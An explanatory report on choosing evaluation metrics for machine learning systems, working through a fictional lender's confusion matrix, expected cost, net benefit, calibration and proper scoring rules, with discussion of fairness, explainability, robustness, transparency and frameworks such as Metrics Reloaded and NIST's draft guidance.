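# Choosing evaluation metrics for machine learning systems, including metrics for explainability, bias, robustness and transparency

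## What a metric measures, and what accuracy leaves out

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples rather than written rules. To predict which loans will go bad, for example, a learning procedure works through thousands of past loans and their outcomes. It produces a model, a program that takes a new case and returns a prediction. An evaluation metric is a rule that turns observations of such a system into a number. Banks, hospitals, police forces and regulators act on these numbers when they buy a system, release it or switch it off.

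Developers have traditionally looked first at accuracy, the share of answers that are right. In *Trustworthy AI*, a survey for people who build such systems, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) called accuracy "far from sufficient" as a sign of whether a system deserves trust. Among the qualities it misses, they listed robustness, fairness, explainability and transparency, which this report calls the trust properties. Calculating accuracy by hand is the easiest way to see why it misses them.

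A model can score well on the loans it learned from simply by memorising them, so developers split the data into a training set, which they can use however they like, and a test set, which they use to compare models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the field's "one simple trick". *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) says the purpose is to estimate how well a model will do on cases it has never seen.

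### Four counts from 10,000 loan applications

A fictional lender, with figures invented for illustration, wants a model to screen applicants. Its test set holds 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default, so the prevalence of default (the share of cases in which the event occurs) is 10%. The lender knows who would default because it lent to everybody for a trial period. Real lenders seldom find out whether the applicants they refused would have defaulted.

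The model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone at or above a fixed value, called the decision threshold. A refused applicant is called a "positive", as in a medical test, because the system has flagged the case. Sorting the applicants by the model's prediction and by whether they would default if given a loan produces a table called a confusion matrix.

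| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 750 (true positives) | 1,514 (false positives) | 2,264 |
| Approved | 250 (false negatives) | 7,486 (true negatives) | 7,736 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The basic metrics are all fractions of these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right: (750 + 7,486) / 10,000 = 82.4%.
- True positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the model flagged, which many authors call recall or sensitivity: 750 / 1,000 = 75%.
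- False positive rate, the share of good payers whom the model flagged: 1,514 / 9,000 = 16.8%.
- Precision, the share of flagged applicants who would really have defaulted: 750 / 2,264 = 33.1%.

The model catches three in four defaulters, but for each one it also rejects about two people who would have repaid the loan. The accuracy figure of 82.4% doesn't show either of these rates.

### Ninety per cent for approving everyone

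If the lender instead approved all 10,000 applicants without using the model, it would be right about the 9,000 who repay and wrong about the 1,000 who don't, for an accuracy of 90%. Its true positive rate would be zero, and its precision would be undefined (zero over zero) because it flags nobody. Yet its accuracy would be almost eight percentage points higher than the model's, because accuracy counts all errors equally and the model makes 1,764 errors rather than 1,000. Accuracy doesn't account for whether a wrongful refusal costs the lender as much as an unpaid loan.

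Real loan data produce the same result. In *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of about 307,000 applications to the lender Home Credit, roughly 8% of which ended in default. They trained four standard prediction methods on about 246,000 of these applications. Three of the methods reached 91.9% accuracy without flagging any applicant as a likely defaulter. The fourth reached 92.0% and identified one in every 200 defaulters.

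The three models that flagged nobody had still learned something about who defaults. They ranked a random defaulter above a random good payer 64% to 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, but accuracy did not reflect this. Tanna and colleagues ran them at the standard threshold of 0.5, and when default is this rare, the models rate hardly any applicant as more likely than not to default. The researchers note that reweighting the training data or moving the threshold would recover the missing detections.

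Choosing by accuracy can also mean picking the worse of two working models. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares versions of a screening model for opioid misuse. One is 86.7% accurate and finds 87 of the 226 people in the test set with a history of misuse. The other is 83.6% accurate and finds 116. The second looks better for screening, which is meant to find people at risk, though it still misses nearly half of the 226. Specialists already know about this problem. Even so, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, reports that its own field still tends to use accuracy where disease is rare, and suggests that this may partly explain why systems perform worse in hospitals than their reported results would imply.

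### What never enters the average

Replacing accuracy with the true positive rate and precision deals with the lender that approves everyone, but it does much less for the trust properties. Accuracy is the number of applicants the model got right divided by 10,000. The calculation includes nothing about who the applicants were, what the model relied on, how it would treat applicants unlike these, or what the lender told anyone. If the right and wrong results were shuffled among the applicants, accuracy would still be 82.4%. The other metrics use four counts instead of one, but those counts leave out the same information.

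A system is unfairly biased when its decisions or errors systematically disadvantage the members of some group without good justification. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, says such bias can arise without prejudice or intent.

An average such as overall accuracy doesn't show who is affected by the errors. The 1,514 good payers whom the lender refuses might be spread proportionally across the country or live mostly in a few districts, and the confusion matrix would be the same. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, reports one that was 92.34% accurate overall but 65.91% accurate on its worst subgroup. Some of a gap like that may be due to chance, since the worst of many small groups tends to look worse than it is. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that developers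 can often build several equally accurate models that approve men and women at different rates, so a lender can often choose between such models without giving up accuracy.

Of the four properties, bias is the closest to what an ordinary test measures. An evaluator who knows which group each applicant belongs to can count the same answers again by group. The difficulty is knowing which groups to use. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to find the groups, and the gaps between them were wider than those between the categories in the patients' records. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 in one discovered subgroup to 0.92 in another. Disease was far more common in some subgroups than in others, which explains part of the spread but not all of it, because sensitivity also differed significantly in 7 of 15 subgroups.

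Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a model makes its decisions. An explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model did and is not merely plausible.

Even a full list of a model's test answers doesn't show how it reached them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. It relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they already thought cancerous. Ink is an excellent clue on test photographs from the same source, so relying on it would have raised the network's accuracy. But in a clinic where the network is supposed to help the doctor decide, the lesions may not have been marked yet.

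Being refused a loan without a reason is a grievance in itself. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how two equally accurate models can give the same applicant opposite decisions, so a model's accuracy doesn't explain why it refused a particular person. Lenders may send refused applicants a notice that gives reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use such notices as their test case in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They find that the existing criteria for a faithful explanation disagree with one another, which makes it hard to settle whether an explanation is faithful by adding one more score.

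Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs are damaged, when someone tampers with them, or when the data in use differ from the test data. The last of these is called distribution shift, and a recession would cause it for the lender.

A test score measures performance on the test set, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that it may say little about performance on other inputs. They trained 50 copies of the same image-recognition network on the same data, changing only the random numbers that start the training. The copies performed nearly identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the standard test barely predicted its rank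 on the pixelated images. The networks are now old, but the reasoning still applies, because training that rewards only the standard score does not favor robust copies over fragile ones.

Transparency is the extent to which people outside the development team can get information about a system, including its purpose, data, test results and failures. Some papers, such as *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), combine it with explainability. Li and colleagues separate the two with good reason, since a lender could publish every design document for a model that nobody can explain, or explain each refusal carefully while keeping the model's error rates secret.

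Test results capture transparency least of all, because it depends on the organisation's conduct as much as on the model. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a *Summary* (2025) of a test of the face-search algorithm that police forces run on their national database. The algorithm's false positive identification rate, roughly how often it offers a match for someone who isn't in the database, was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, as Quinn reported in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. Those rates apply to a lower setting of the tool, and according to a news report in the AI Incident Database the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias. On 5 December the UK's data protection regulator complained, in the ICO's *Statement on the National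 Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The error rates, however precise, could not have shown that the regulator didn't know about the problem.

Accuracy still matters. NIST treats validity and reliability, which include accuracy, as the base for the other qualities, and a fair, well-documented model is useless if it is usually wrong. But a high accuracy score is not evidence of the other qualities. A composite trust score, which averages several qualities into one number, has a similar problem, because a high average can hide a low score on one of them.

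### The margin of error, and what it does not cover

Every figure so far is an estimate. Another 10,000 applicants from the same population would have produced slightly different counts. For a share p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The lender's accuracy of 82.4% has a margin of about 0.7 points either way. The true positive rate is measured only on the 1,000 defaulters, so its margin is wider, about 2.7 points. For a group with only 100 defaulters in the test set, the margin would be 8 or 9 points, and a difference between two such groups could easily be due to chance.

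The right margin of error for a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually care about generalized accuracy, which is less certain because the test questions were chosen partly by chance. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, gives results for language models (systems that write text) on a set of science questions. Some pairs of models that differ significantly on the fixed questions may not differ significantly once the margin allows for other questions that might have been asked. Even this wider margin assumes that future cases resemble the test, so it doesn't account for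 changes such as a recession.

A larger test set only narrows the margin of error. With ten million applicants, the lender would know its accuracy to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but would know no more than before about which applicants the errors affect. That is a problem of validity, the extent to which a metric measures the quality it is said to measure, and more data of the same kind does not improve it. If the skin-lesion network had been tested on a million more photographs with ink on them, its accuracy would have been very precise but would still have partly measured how well it could find ink.

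## Stating the decision, the people affected and the quality to be measured

A metric is valid only for some purpose, so choosing one starts with the decision that the number will inform.

Many researchers do not start with the decision, the people affected or the quality to be measured. In medical imaging, they often compare methods through competitions in which every team's program analyses the same images. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, report how the organisers of competitions held between 2018 and 2022 justified their metrics. The organisers gave no reason in more than half of the competitions, and in a quarter they said that the metric was a common one. Three competitions based their final rankings on two metrics that were the same metric under different names.

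ROADMAP, a catalogue that radiology researchers published in 2026, should make that last mistake less common. It lists 207 metrics for medical AI, gives alternative names for many of them, and links each to one or more of 18 criteria, such as calibration, fairness and readability. But a hospital needs to know what it will do with the result before it can sensibly choose a metric.

### Five questions about the decision

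The first step is to write down the answers to five questions before anyone calculates a score. The answers here are the fictional lender's.

1. What decision does the output feed? The lender approves or refuses a loan. If it used the same predictions to set interest rates, it would matter whether an applicant's risk was 2% or 4%. For a lender that refuses only people at much higher risk, that difference changes nothing.
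2. Who acts on it? If a computer refuses applicants automatically, the model's error rates are also the lender's. If a loan officer can overrule the prediction, the lender needs to test the officers and the model together, because the officers may correct the model's mistakes or add their own.
3. Whom does each kind of error harm? The 1,514 good payers whom the model refuses go without a loan, and the lender loses the interest. When one of the 250 missed defaulters gets a loan, the lender loses money, but the borrower also ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. A lender that counts only its own losses misses part of the harm in both cases.
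4. Do the cases compete for limited places? The model approves 7,736 applicants. If the lender had money for only 5,000 loans, it would have to turn away 2,736 of them, and one person's result would depend on who else had applied. What would matter then is whether the model ranks applicants correctly around the 5,000th place.
5. What data will exist at the time of use? The lender's files on old loans include reminder letters, which are an excellent predictor of default. It sends them only after a borrower has missed a payment, so a new applicant has none. A model that relied on them would do very well on old files and fail on the day someone applies.

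Usually no single person can answer all five. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing explains that developers know their model well but rarely know how resellers and customers will use it, while end users know what they need but lack the developers' technical insight. It also distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. A supplier could verify that a credit model finds 75% of the defaulters in the supplier's own test data, but validating the model takes someone who knows the lender's applicants and business.

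A worksheet from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University covers some of the same points. It has six fields: the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad impacts, and the metrics. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) tried it with specialists in US financial services, who suggested uses such as drafting credit memos and filing reports of suspicious activity. The researchers then used a language model to help expand these into 107 test scenarios, and people reviewed the results at each of three stages.

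The worksheet sensibly puts metrics last, after the people and the harms. It has no separate field for limited capacity or for the data available at the time of use, so the lender would have to add those questions. The answers also came from people inside the industry, and an applicant might have listed other harms. *CIRCLE* (2026), another evaluation framework, begins with people outside the teams that build AI. Its first stage is to find out which properties they expect the system to have where it will operate.

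### From a concept to a number

At this stage, people usually ask for a broad quality such as safety or fairness. Measurement specialists call this a construct, which *Branching Out* (2025), following earlier work, defines as an abstract concept that someone chooses or creates to explain a phenomenon. Nobody can observe fairness directly. An evaluator has to define it precisely, find an instrument that collects the right observations, and calculate a number from them, and each step can go wrong even when the others are done correctly.

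Suppose the lender defines fairness as giving the same chance of approval to men and women who would repay. A woman who complains of unfair treatment may mean something else, for example that the lender judged her on statistics about people like her instead of her own payment history. The lender could measure fairness perfectly by its own definition and still not know whether her complaint is justified.

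To measure fairness as it has defined it, the lender needs records of each applicant's sex, the model's decision and whether the borrower repaid. If the lender stopped collecting outcomes after a year, a three-year loan that defaulted in its second year would count as repaid. Real lenders have a worse problem, because without outcomes for the people they refused, they can measure fairness only among applicants their previous system approved.

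Turning the observations into a number requires deciding what to count and how to average it. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for medical images, warns that researchers often ignore that some patients contribute more images than others. If one patient supplied 90 images and ten others supplied one each, that one patient would account for 90% of the weight in an average over all the images. Reinke and colleagues warn that different code libraries may also give different scores for the same metric, partly because there is no standard way to extract an object's boundary from an image.

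The same steps apply to "safe". A company might define a safe customer-service agent as one that never reveals one customer's data to another. It could send the agent several hundred messages that try to extract such data and report the share that succeed, though a low share may only mean that the testers did not think of the messages that would have worked.

One way to test the whole chain is to ask what else could have produced the number. For the skin-lesion network in the previous section, ink could have produced it.

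NIST accepts in its outline that evaluators cannot turn every objective into testable criteria. Its example is user satisfaction, which an evaluator could break down into small metrics for automated testing or leave as an abstract concept. Social science methods such as interviews can help evaluators assess abstract concepts, though with less precision. The lender might well learn more about whether applicants understand its refusal letters from twenty interviews than from a readability score.

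### How Metrics Reloaded leads to a metric

*Metrics Reloaded*, published in *Nature Methods* in 2024, is a detailed attempt to make this first step routine for medical and biological images. Its recommendations come from a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of surveys and revise their proposals until enough of them agree. The consortium of 73 experts used five workshops and nine surveys between 2020 and 2022. Each of the ten parts of the final framework needed more than 75% agreement, and all ten passed, with disagreement between 0% and 7%.

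Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than a trial would be. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a method for showing quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another. They relied instead on the experts' consensus, on comments from other researchers and on trying the framework on a range of biomedical problems. None of these shows whether hospitals that follow the framework end up with better systems.

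A user begins with what the consortium calls a "problem fingerprint", a list of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The user first records whether the task is to label a whole image, locate objects in it or outline them. Next come the needs of the application, such as whether borders must be exact or some errors are more serious than others, and the size and shape of the structures in the image. The questions about the data cover how common each class is, how reliable the experts' labels are and whether several images come from the same patient. The last group covers the algorithm's output, for instance whether it includes a score for each class.

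These answers can lead to different metrics for the same algorithm. Doctors planning radiotherapy need exact outlines of a tumour, while biologists tracking cells may care mostly about where each cell's centre is. Both groups could use the same network, but they should judge it by different metrics, and neither should simply reuse the error measure that the developers trained it with. Sometimes a simpler number is enough. Reinke and colleagues suggest that a clinician may need only the liver's volume from a liver scan, and the framework allows such custom metrics.

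From the fingerprint, the user follows a flowchart whose branches depend on the answers. Loan applications aren't images, but sorting them into defaulters and payers is the same kind of task as giving each scan a single label, so the lender can follow that path:

- The lender's two kinds of error have different costs, so the first recommendation is expected cost, which works like accuracy except that each kind of error has its own weight.
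- It has a fixed decision threshold, so it can add a metric for each class, such as the true positive rate.
- To see how well the model ranks applicants at every possible threshold, it adds AUROC, the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher score than a random good payer.
- If it wants to rely on the probabilities themselves, it adds a calibration metric, which compares them with how often people really default.

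Plain accuracy is not among the four because the lender's answer about costs ruled it out at the first branch. The framework allows accuracy in some cases where all errors are equally serious.

Reinke and colleagues give an example of what happens when researchers skip these questions. In brain scans, a leading algorithm could score impressively on a popular metric while consistently missing small tumours that matter for the patient. Suppose an expert marks four tumours on a scan, one of 10,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and three of 50 voxels each. The algorithm outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the other three, so it finds 98.5% of the tumour voxels but only one of the four tumours. Its Dice score, a widely used measure of overlap that divides twice the shared volume by the sum of the two outlined volumes, is 99.3%.

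Counting tumours instead of voxels would fix this. In the fingerprint's terms, the researchers have treated finding objects as outlining them, a mistake that Maier-Hein and colleagues list as common. Even when the task is outlining, they generally advise adding a metric of how well the boundaries match, because overlap captures little about shape and is unreliable for small structures. The overlap metric is still needed, because a boundary metric may miss holes inside an object.

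Much of this applies outside brain scans. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, a companion paper from 62 experts, identifies 37 pitfalls that can occur with any type of imaging. Some of them, such as rare classes and unreliable labels, also affect lenders. But the original framework only covers systems that sort things into categories, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes replies to customers. Its flowchart is also long, so the consortium built an online tool and added shortcuts for 21 common uses.

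### NIST's draft for all kinds of AI

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026) covers language models and agents as well as ordinary prediction models. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and a "TEVV-Athlon" is an assessment that an organisation assembles for its own purposes. It consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

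Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The draft illustrates them by building a sample assessment. For the lender, they would run roughly like this:

1. Articulate and organize: the lender states its objective, say fewer unpaid loans without unfair refusals, and organises the evaluation around it.
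2. Define and construct: it decides which qualities to measure, such as the detection of defaulters and the treatment of different groups, and designs a test for each.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests and collects the results.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it considers the results together, including what the tests left out, and works out what they mean for the decision to use the model.

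*Metrics Reloaded* leads its users to specific metrics, but NIST's framework contains no standard list of tests, so an organisation could work through all four stages conscientiously and still choose accuracy. Marks, a risk consultant, sees this flexibility as a strength, because organisations tend to turn fixed lists into box-ticking. He also highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A supplier that tunes its model until it passes a buyer's test may have improved little except the test result. Marks wants buyers to ask what an evaluation did not test before they rely on a pass.

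Both points are fair, but the freedom suits organisations that already have someone who can choose a metric. A small lender without a statistician would probably get more help from a flowchart.

NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026 and appears not to have published a revised version by early December. Its separate project for a testing standard is at an earlier stage, and on 30 July 2026 NIST still listed only the draft outline. A buyer can borrow ideas from both documents but can't yet ask a supplier to certify that it meets either.

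### Six decisions compared

The choices in this table follow from the five questions. They are starting points, since a different decision in the same field may need a different metric.

| Decision | Costly error | Fitting primary metric | Common wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: whom to send for further tests | Sending home someone who has the disease | True positive rate, at a false positive rate the clinic can handle | Accuracy |
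| Lending: whom to refuse | An unpaid loan or, for the applicant, a wrongful refusal | Expected cost, with a weight for each error | Accuracy |
| Fraud review: which cases a fixed staff should check | Spending the day's checks on honest transactions | Precision among the cases the staff can check | AUROC over all transactions |
| Recommendation: what to show in a few places | Showing things that people regret choosing | Users' later satisfaction, in a randomised comparison with the old system | Clicks |
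| Image segmentation: where the tumours are | Missing a small tumour | Share of tumours found, with a boundary metric for the outlines | Dice score over the whole scan |
| Customer-service agent: how to settle a request | A wrong refund, or an unsolved problem marked as solved | Share of requests settled correctly, checked against company records | Share of conversations that end without a human |

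The diagnosis row is for a first screening, after which other tests will catch most false alarms. If surgeons used the same model to decide whom to operate on, the more serious error would be operating on a healthy person, and precision would matter more.

The choice of metric depends partly on how many cases staff can review. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transactions a day and its staff can check 200 for fraud. If 120 of those 200 turn out to be fraudulent, precision is 60%. Because the number of checks is fixed, a model with higher precision also catches more fraud, so the bank doesn't face the lender's trade-off between the two. AUROC depends on the order of all 100,000 transactions, so a developer could raise it by ranking the other 99,800 better without helping the staff catch any more fraud. If some frauds are much larger than others, the bank should measure the money saved instead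 of the number of frauds caught.

Clicks on recommendations arrive within seconds, while satisfaction may take weeks to show. A company that needs quick feedback can use clicks, provided it checks from time to time that the versions with more clicks also leave people more satisfied, since a misleading headline gets plenty of clicks from people who then regret clicking.

The usual score for customer-service agents, how often customers end a conversation without reaching a human, has a similar fault. It also counts customers who give up in frustration, so the score can go up when a company makes its agent worse.

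## Matching the performance metric to the decision

The lender's first recommended metric was expected cost. The weights it gives to the two kinds of error also determine the decision threshold.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose the lender loses $9,000 on a typical default and forgoes $1,000 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If an applicant's probability of default is p, approving the loan costs $9,000 × p on average, and refusing it costs $1,000 × (1 − p). The two costs are equal when p is 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000), or 10%. At a probability of 20%, approving would cost $1,800 on average and refusing $800, so the lender should refuse, even though the applicant would probably repay.

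The lender's confusion matrix comes from this 10% threshold. The table compares the model with the two policies that need no model.

| Policy | Unpaid loans | Good payers refused | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 250 | 1,514 | 82.4% | $3.764 million |
| Approve everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 90% | $9 million |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,000 | 10% | $9 million |

The model saves $5.236 million compared with approving everyone, although approving everyone is more accurate. Approving everyone and rejecting everyone cost the same here only because the threshold equals the default rate.

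The lender needs only rough cost estimates to decide whether the model is worth using. With these 1,764 errors, the model is cheaper than both simple policies as long as a default costs between about 2 and 30 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Setting the threshold requires more precise estimates. If the lender also counted $1,000 of harm to each good payer it refuses, the threshold would rise to 2,000 / 11,000, or about 18%, and the lender would refuse fewer people.

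*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) expresses this kind of cost in terms of the error rates. For the lender, the average cost per applicant is $1,000 × 0.9 × the false positive rate, plus $9,000 × 0.1 × the share of defaulters missed. That comes to $151 for wrongful refusals and $225 for unpaid loans, or $376 in all. A lender with a different share of defaulters could use its own figures in the formula, provided the model's error rates stayed the same.

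### Net benefit

Medical researchers often do this calculation without monetary values, using a metric called net benefit. It is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus t / (1 − t) times the share that are false positives, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the multiplier is 1/9, because the lender would accept up to nine wrongful refusals to avoid one default.

The model's net benefit is 750/10,000 − (1,514/10,000)/9, or 0.058. Approving everyone has a net benefit of zero because it produces no positives. The model is therefore worth as much as one that caught 582 defaulters among the 10,000 applicants and refused no good payers. At $9,000 per default, that is the saving of $5.24 million.

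A perfect model would score only 0.10 here, because net benefit can't exceed the prevalence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this ceiling unintuitive. It makes scores hard to compare between populations with different prevalences, but it isn't a problem within one population.

People who disagree about the costs can plot net benefit against the threshold to produce a decision curve. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, these plots usually include lines for "treat all" and "treat none", which in lending correspond to refusing everyone and approving everyone. A model is worth considering at thresholds where its curve lies above both lines. The plot should cover only thresholds that someone might reasonably choose, since net benefit at 90% is irrelevant to a lender that would refuse applicants at a lower risk.

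Net benefit assumes a single yes-or-no decision. A lender that used the probabilities to set interest rates would make many different decisions with them. *The continuous net benefit*, by Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, extends the metric to such cases.

### Two questions that narrow the choice

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) matches the common metrics to decisions using two questions. The first is whether the organisation can decide each case separately or the cases compete for a fixed number of places. The second is whether the person choosing the model already knows the threshold or, where cases compete, the number of places.

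| | Separate decisions | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number of places known | Net benefit (accuracy, if both errors cost the same) | Precision at K, recall at K |
| Threshold or number of places uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, precision-recall area |

The lender decides each application separately and knows its threshold, so it should use net benefit or expected cost. Accuracy is a special case of these metrics, for when both kinds of error are equally bad. The threshold is then 50% and the total cost is proportional to the number of errors, so the most accurate model also has the lowest cost. Flores and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely realistic. In prostate cancer screening, it would give an unnecessary treatment, which can cause erectile dysfunction, the same weight as a missed cancer, which can kill.

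The bank can check only 200 transactions a day, so it should use precision at K, the precision among its K highest-scoring cases, with K set to 200. Recall at K, the share of all events that are among those K cases, ranks models in the same order, so the bank can report whichever its staff find easier to understand.

When cases are separate but the threshold is uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score or log loss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 10%, the squared difference is 0.01 if they repay and 0.81 if they default. Lower scores are better, but what counts as low depends on the prevalence. If 10% of applicants default, the lender could score 0.09 just by giving every applicant a probability of 10%.

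The Brier score's connection to decisions is less obvious. Suppose one lender acts at a threshold of 1%, another at 2% and so on up to 99%, and each threshold suits that lender's error costs. The average cost of the model's errors across these lenders is proportional to the Brier score, as long as the cost of a false positive plus the cost of a false negative is the same for every lender.

Log loss also averages over thresholds but gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. When an applicant defaults, the log loss is 2.3 if the model predicted a 10% risk of default, 4.6 if it predicted 1%, and 6.9 if it predicted 0.1%. The Brier score for the same three predictions rises only from 0.81 to 0.998. Log loss therefore suits decisions in which a confident mistake does much more damage than a hesitant one.

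Critics of the Brier score object that it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues accept this and propose versions of both metrics that average only over a plausible range. If the lender thought a default might cost from $4,000 to $19,000, it would average over thresholds from 20% down to 5%.

Their example is tamoxifen, which doctors give to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Guidelines disagree about how high the risk should be, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared four prediction models, including one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. Over all thresholds, that model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that used the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that worked best at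 the thresholds its doctors use.

AUROC is for cases that compete for an uncertain number of places, such as intensive care patients when the number of free beds changes daily. People often use it for decisions made separately for each case too. Flores and colleagues repeat an objection by the statistician David Hand, who showed in 2009 that AUROC also amounts to an average cost over thresholds if the probabilities are accurate, but that the weight of each threshold depends on how often the model produces that score. Two lenders with identical costs but different models would in effect be putting different prices on an unpaid loan.

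### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to find out which metrics researchers use. Among papers on binary classification, 55.8% of those at ICML, a general machine learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% of those at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. The Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

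The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, but the language model had identified the use of accuracy and AUROC well in those. Their conclusion that most of these metrics don't fit the decisions is less secure. Output from a second language model suggested that the papers overwhelmingly concerned separate decisions, but the researchers left that result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. Many conference papers also compare training methods without any particular use in mind, so there are no known harms from errors to include in a net benefit calculation. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that researchers use accuracy habitually than that this led to bad decisions in 2024.

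### Discrimination, calibration and proper metrics

A model can rank people well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Statisticians call the ability to rank people "discrimination". AUROC measures it by pairing every defaulter with every good payer and calculating the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would not change the order of the applicants, so AUROC would stay the same. But no applicant would then have a predicted risk above 1%, so the lender would approve everyone and its errors would cost $9 million.

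The altered model would have lost its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Evaluators can check calibration in increasing detail:

- On average: do as many people default as the model predicted in total? If the probabilities of the 10,000 applicants add up to 800 and 1,000 of them default, the ratio of observed to expected events is 1.25, and the model underestimates risk.
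- In spread: are high predictions too high and low ones too low? A number called the calibration slope falls below 1 when they are.
- At each level of risk: among people with a predicted risk of about 20%, do about 20% default? A calibration plot shows this for the whole range.

Expected calibration error summarises the calibration plot as the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of cases. The plot is more useful, because the error depends on how the evaluator forms the groups and doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. Calibration alone isn't enough. If 10% of applicants had the outcome, a model that gave every applicant a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't separate higher-risk applicants from lower-risk ones.

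Some metrics reward a model for giving wrong probabilities. For example, a group of loan applicants may have a true default risk of 10%. If the model predicts 10% for each of them, its average absolute error is 0.18, because it is off by 0.9 for the tenth who default and by 0.1 for the rest. If it predicts 0%, the average error falls to 0.10. A developer who minimised absolute error would therefore tell the lender that these applicants never default. Average squared error is lower for the correct prediction, at 0.09 compared with 0.10 for a prediction of 0%.

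A metric is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. AUROC and net benefit are only semi-proper, because some wrong forecasts score as well as the true probabilities. For example, dividing every true probability by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged.

Accuracy at a 10% threshold is an improper scoring rule. Even if the lender's model gave the true probabilities, a developer could raise its accuracy from 82.4% to 90% by understating every risk until the lender approved every applicant.

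### A test on 894 women with ovarian tumours

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 metrics by whether they are proper and whether they avoid mixing statistical performance with the value of decisions. Seventeen metrics met both criteria, fourteen met one, and F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate, met neither. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

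They illustrated the metrics with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it from the records of 5,909 patients seen between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women examined between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Surgeons can use the prediction to choose between advanced surgery for cancer and a more conservative operation.

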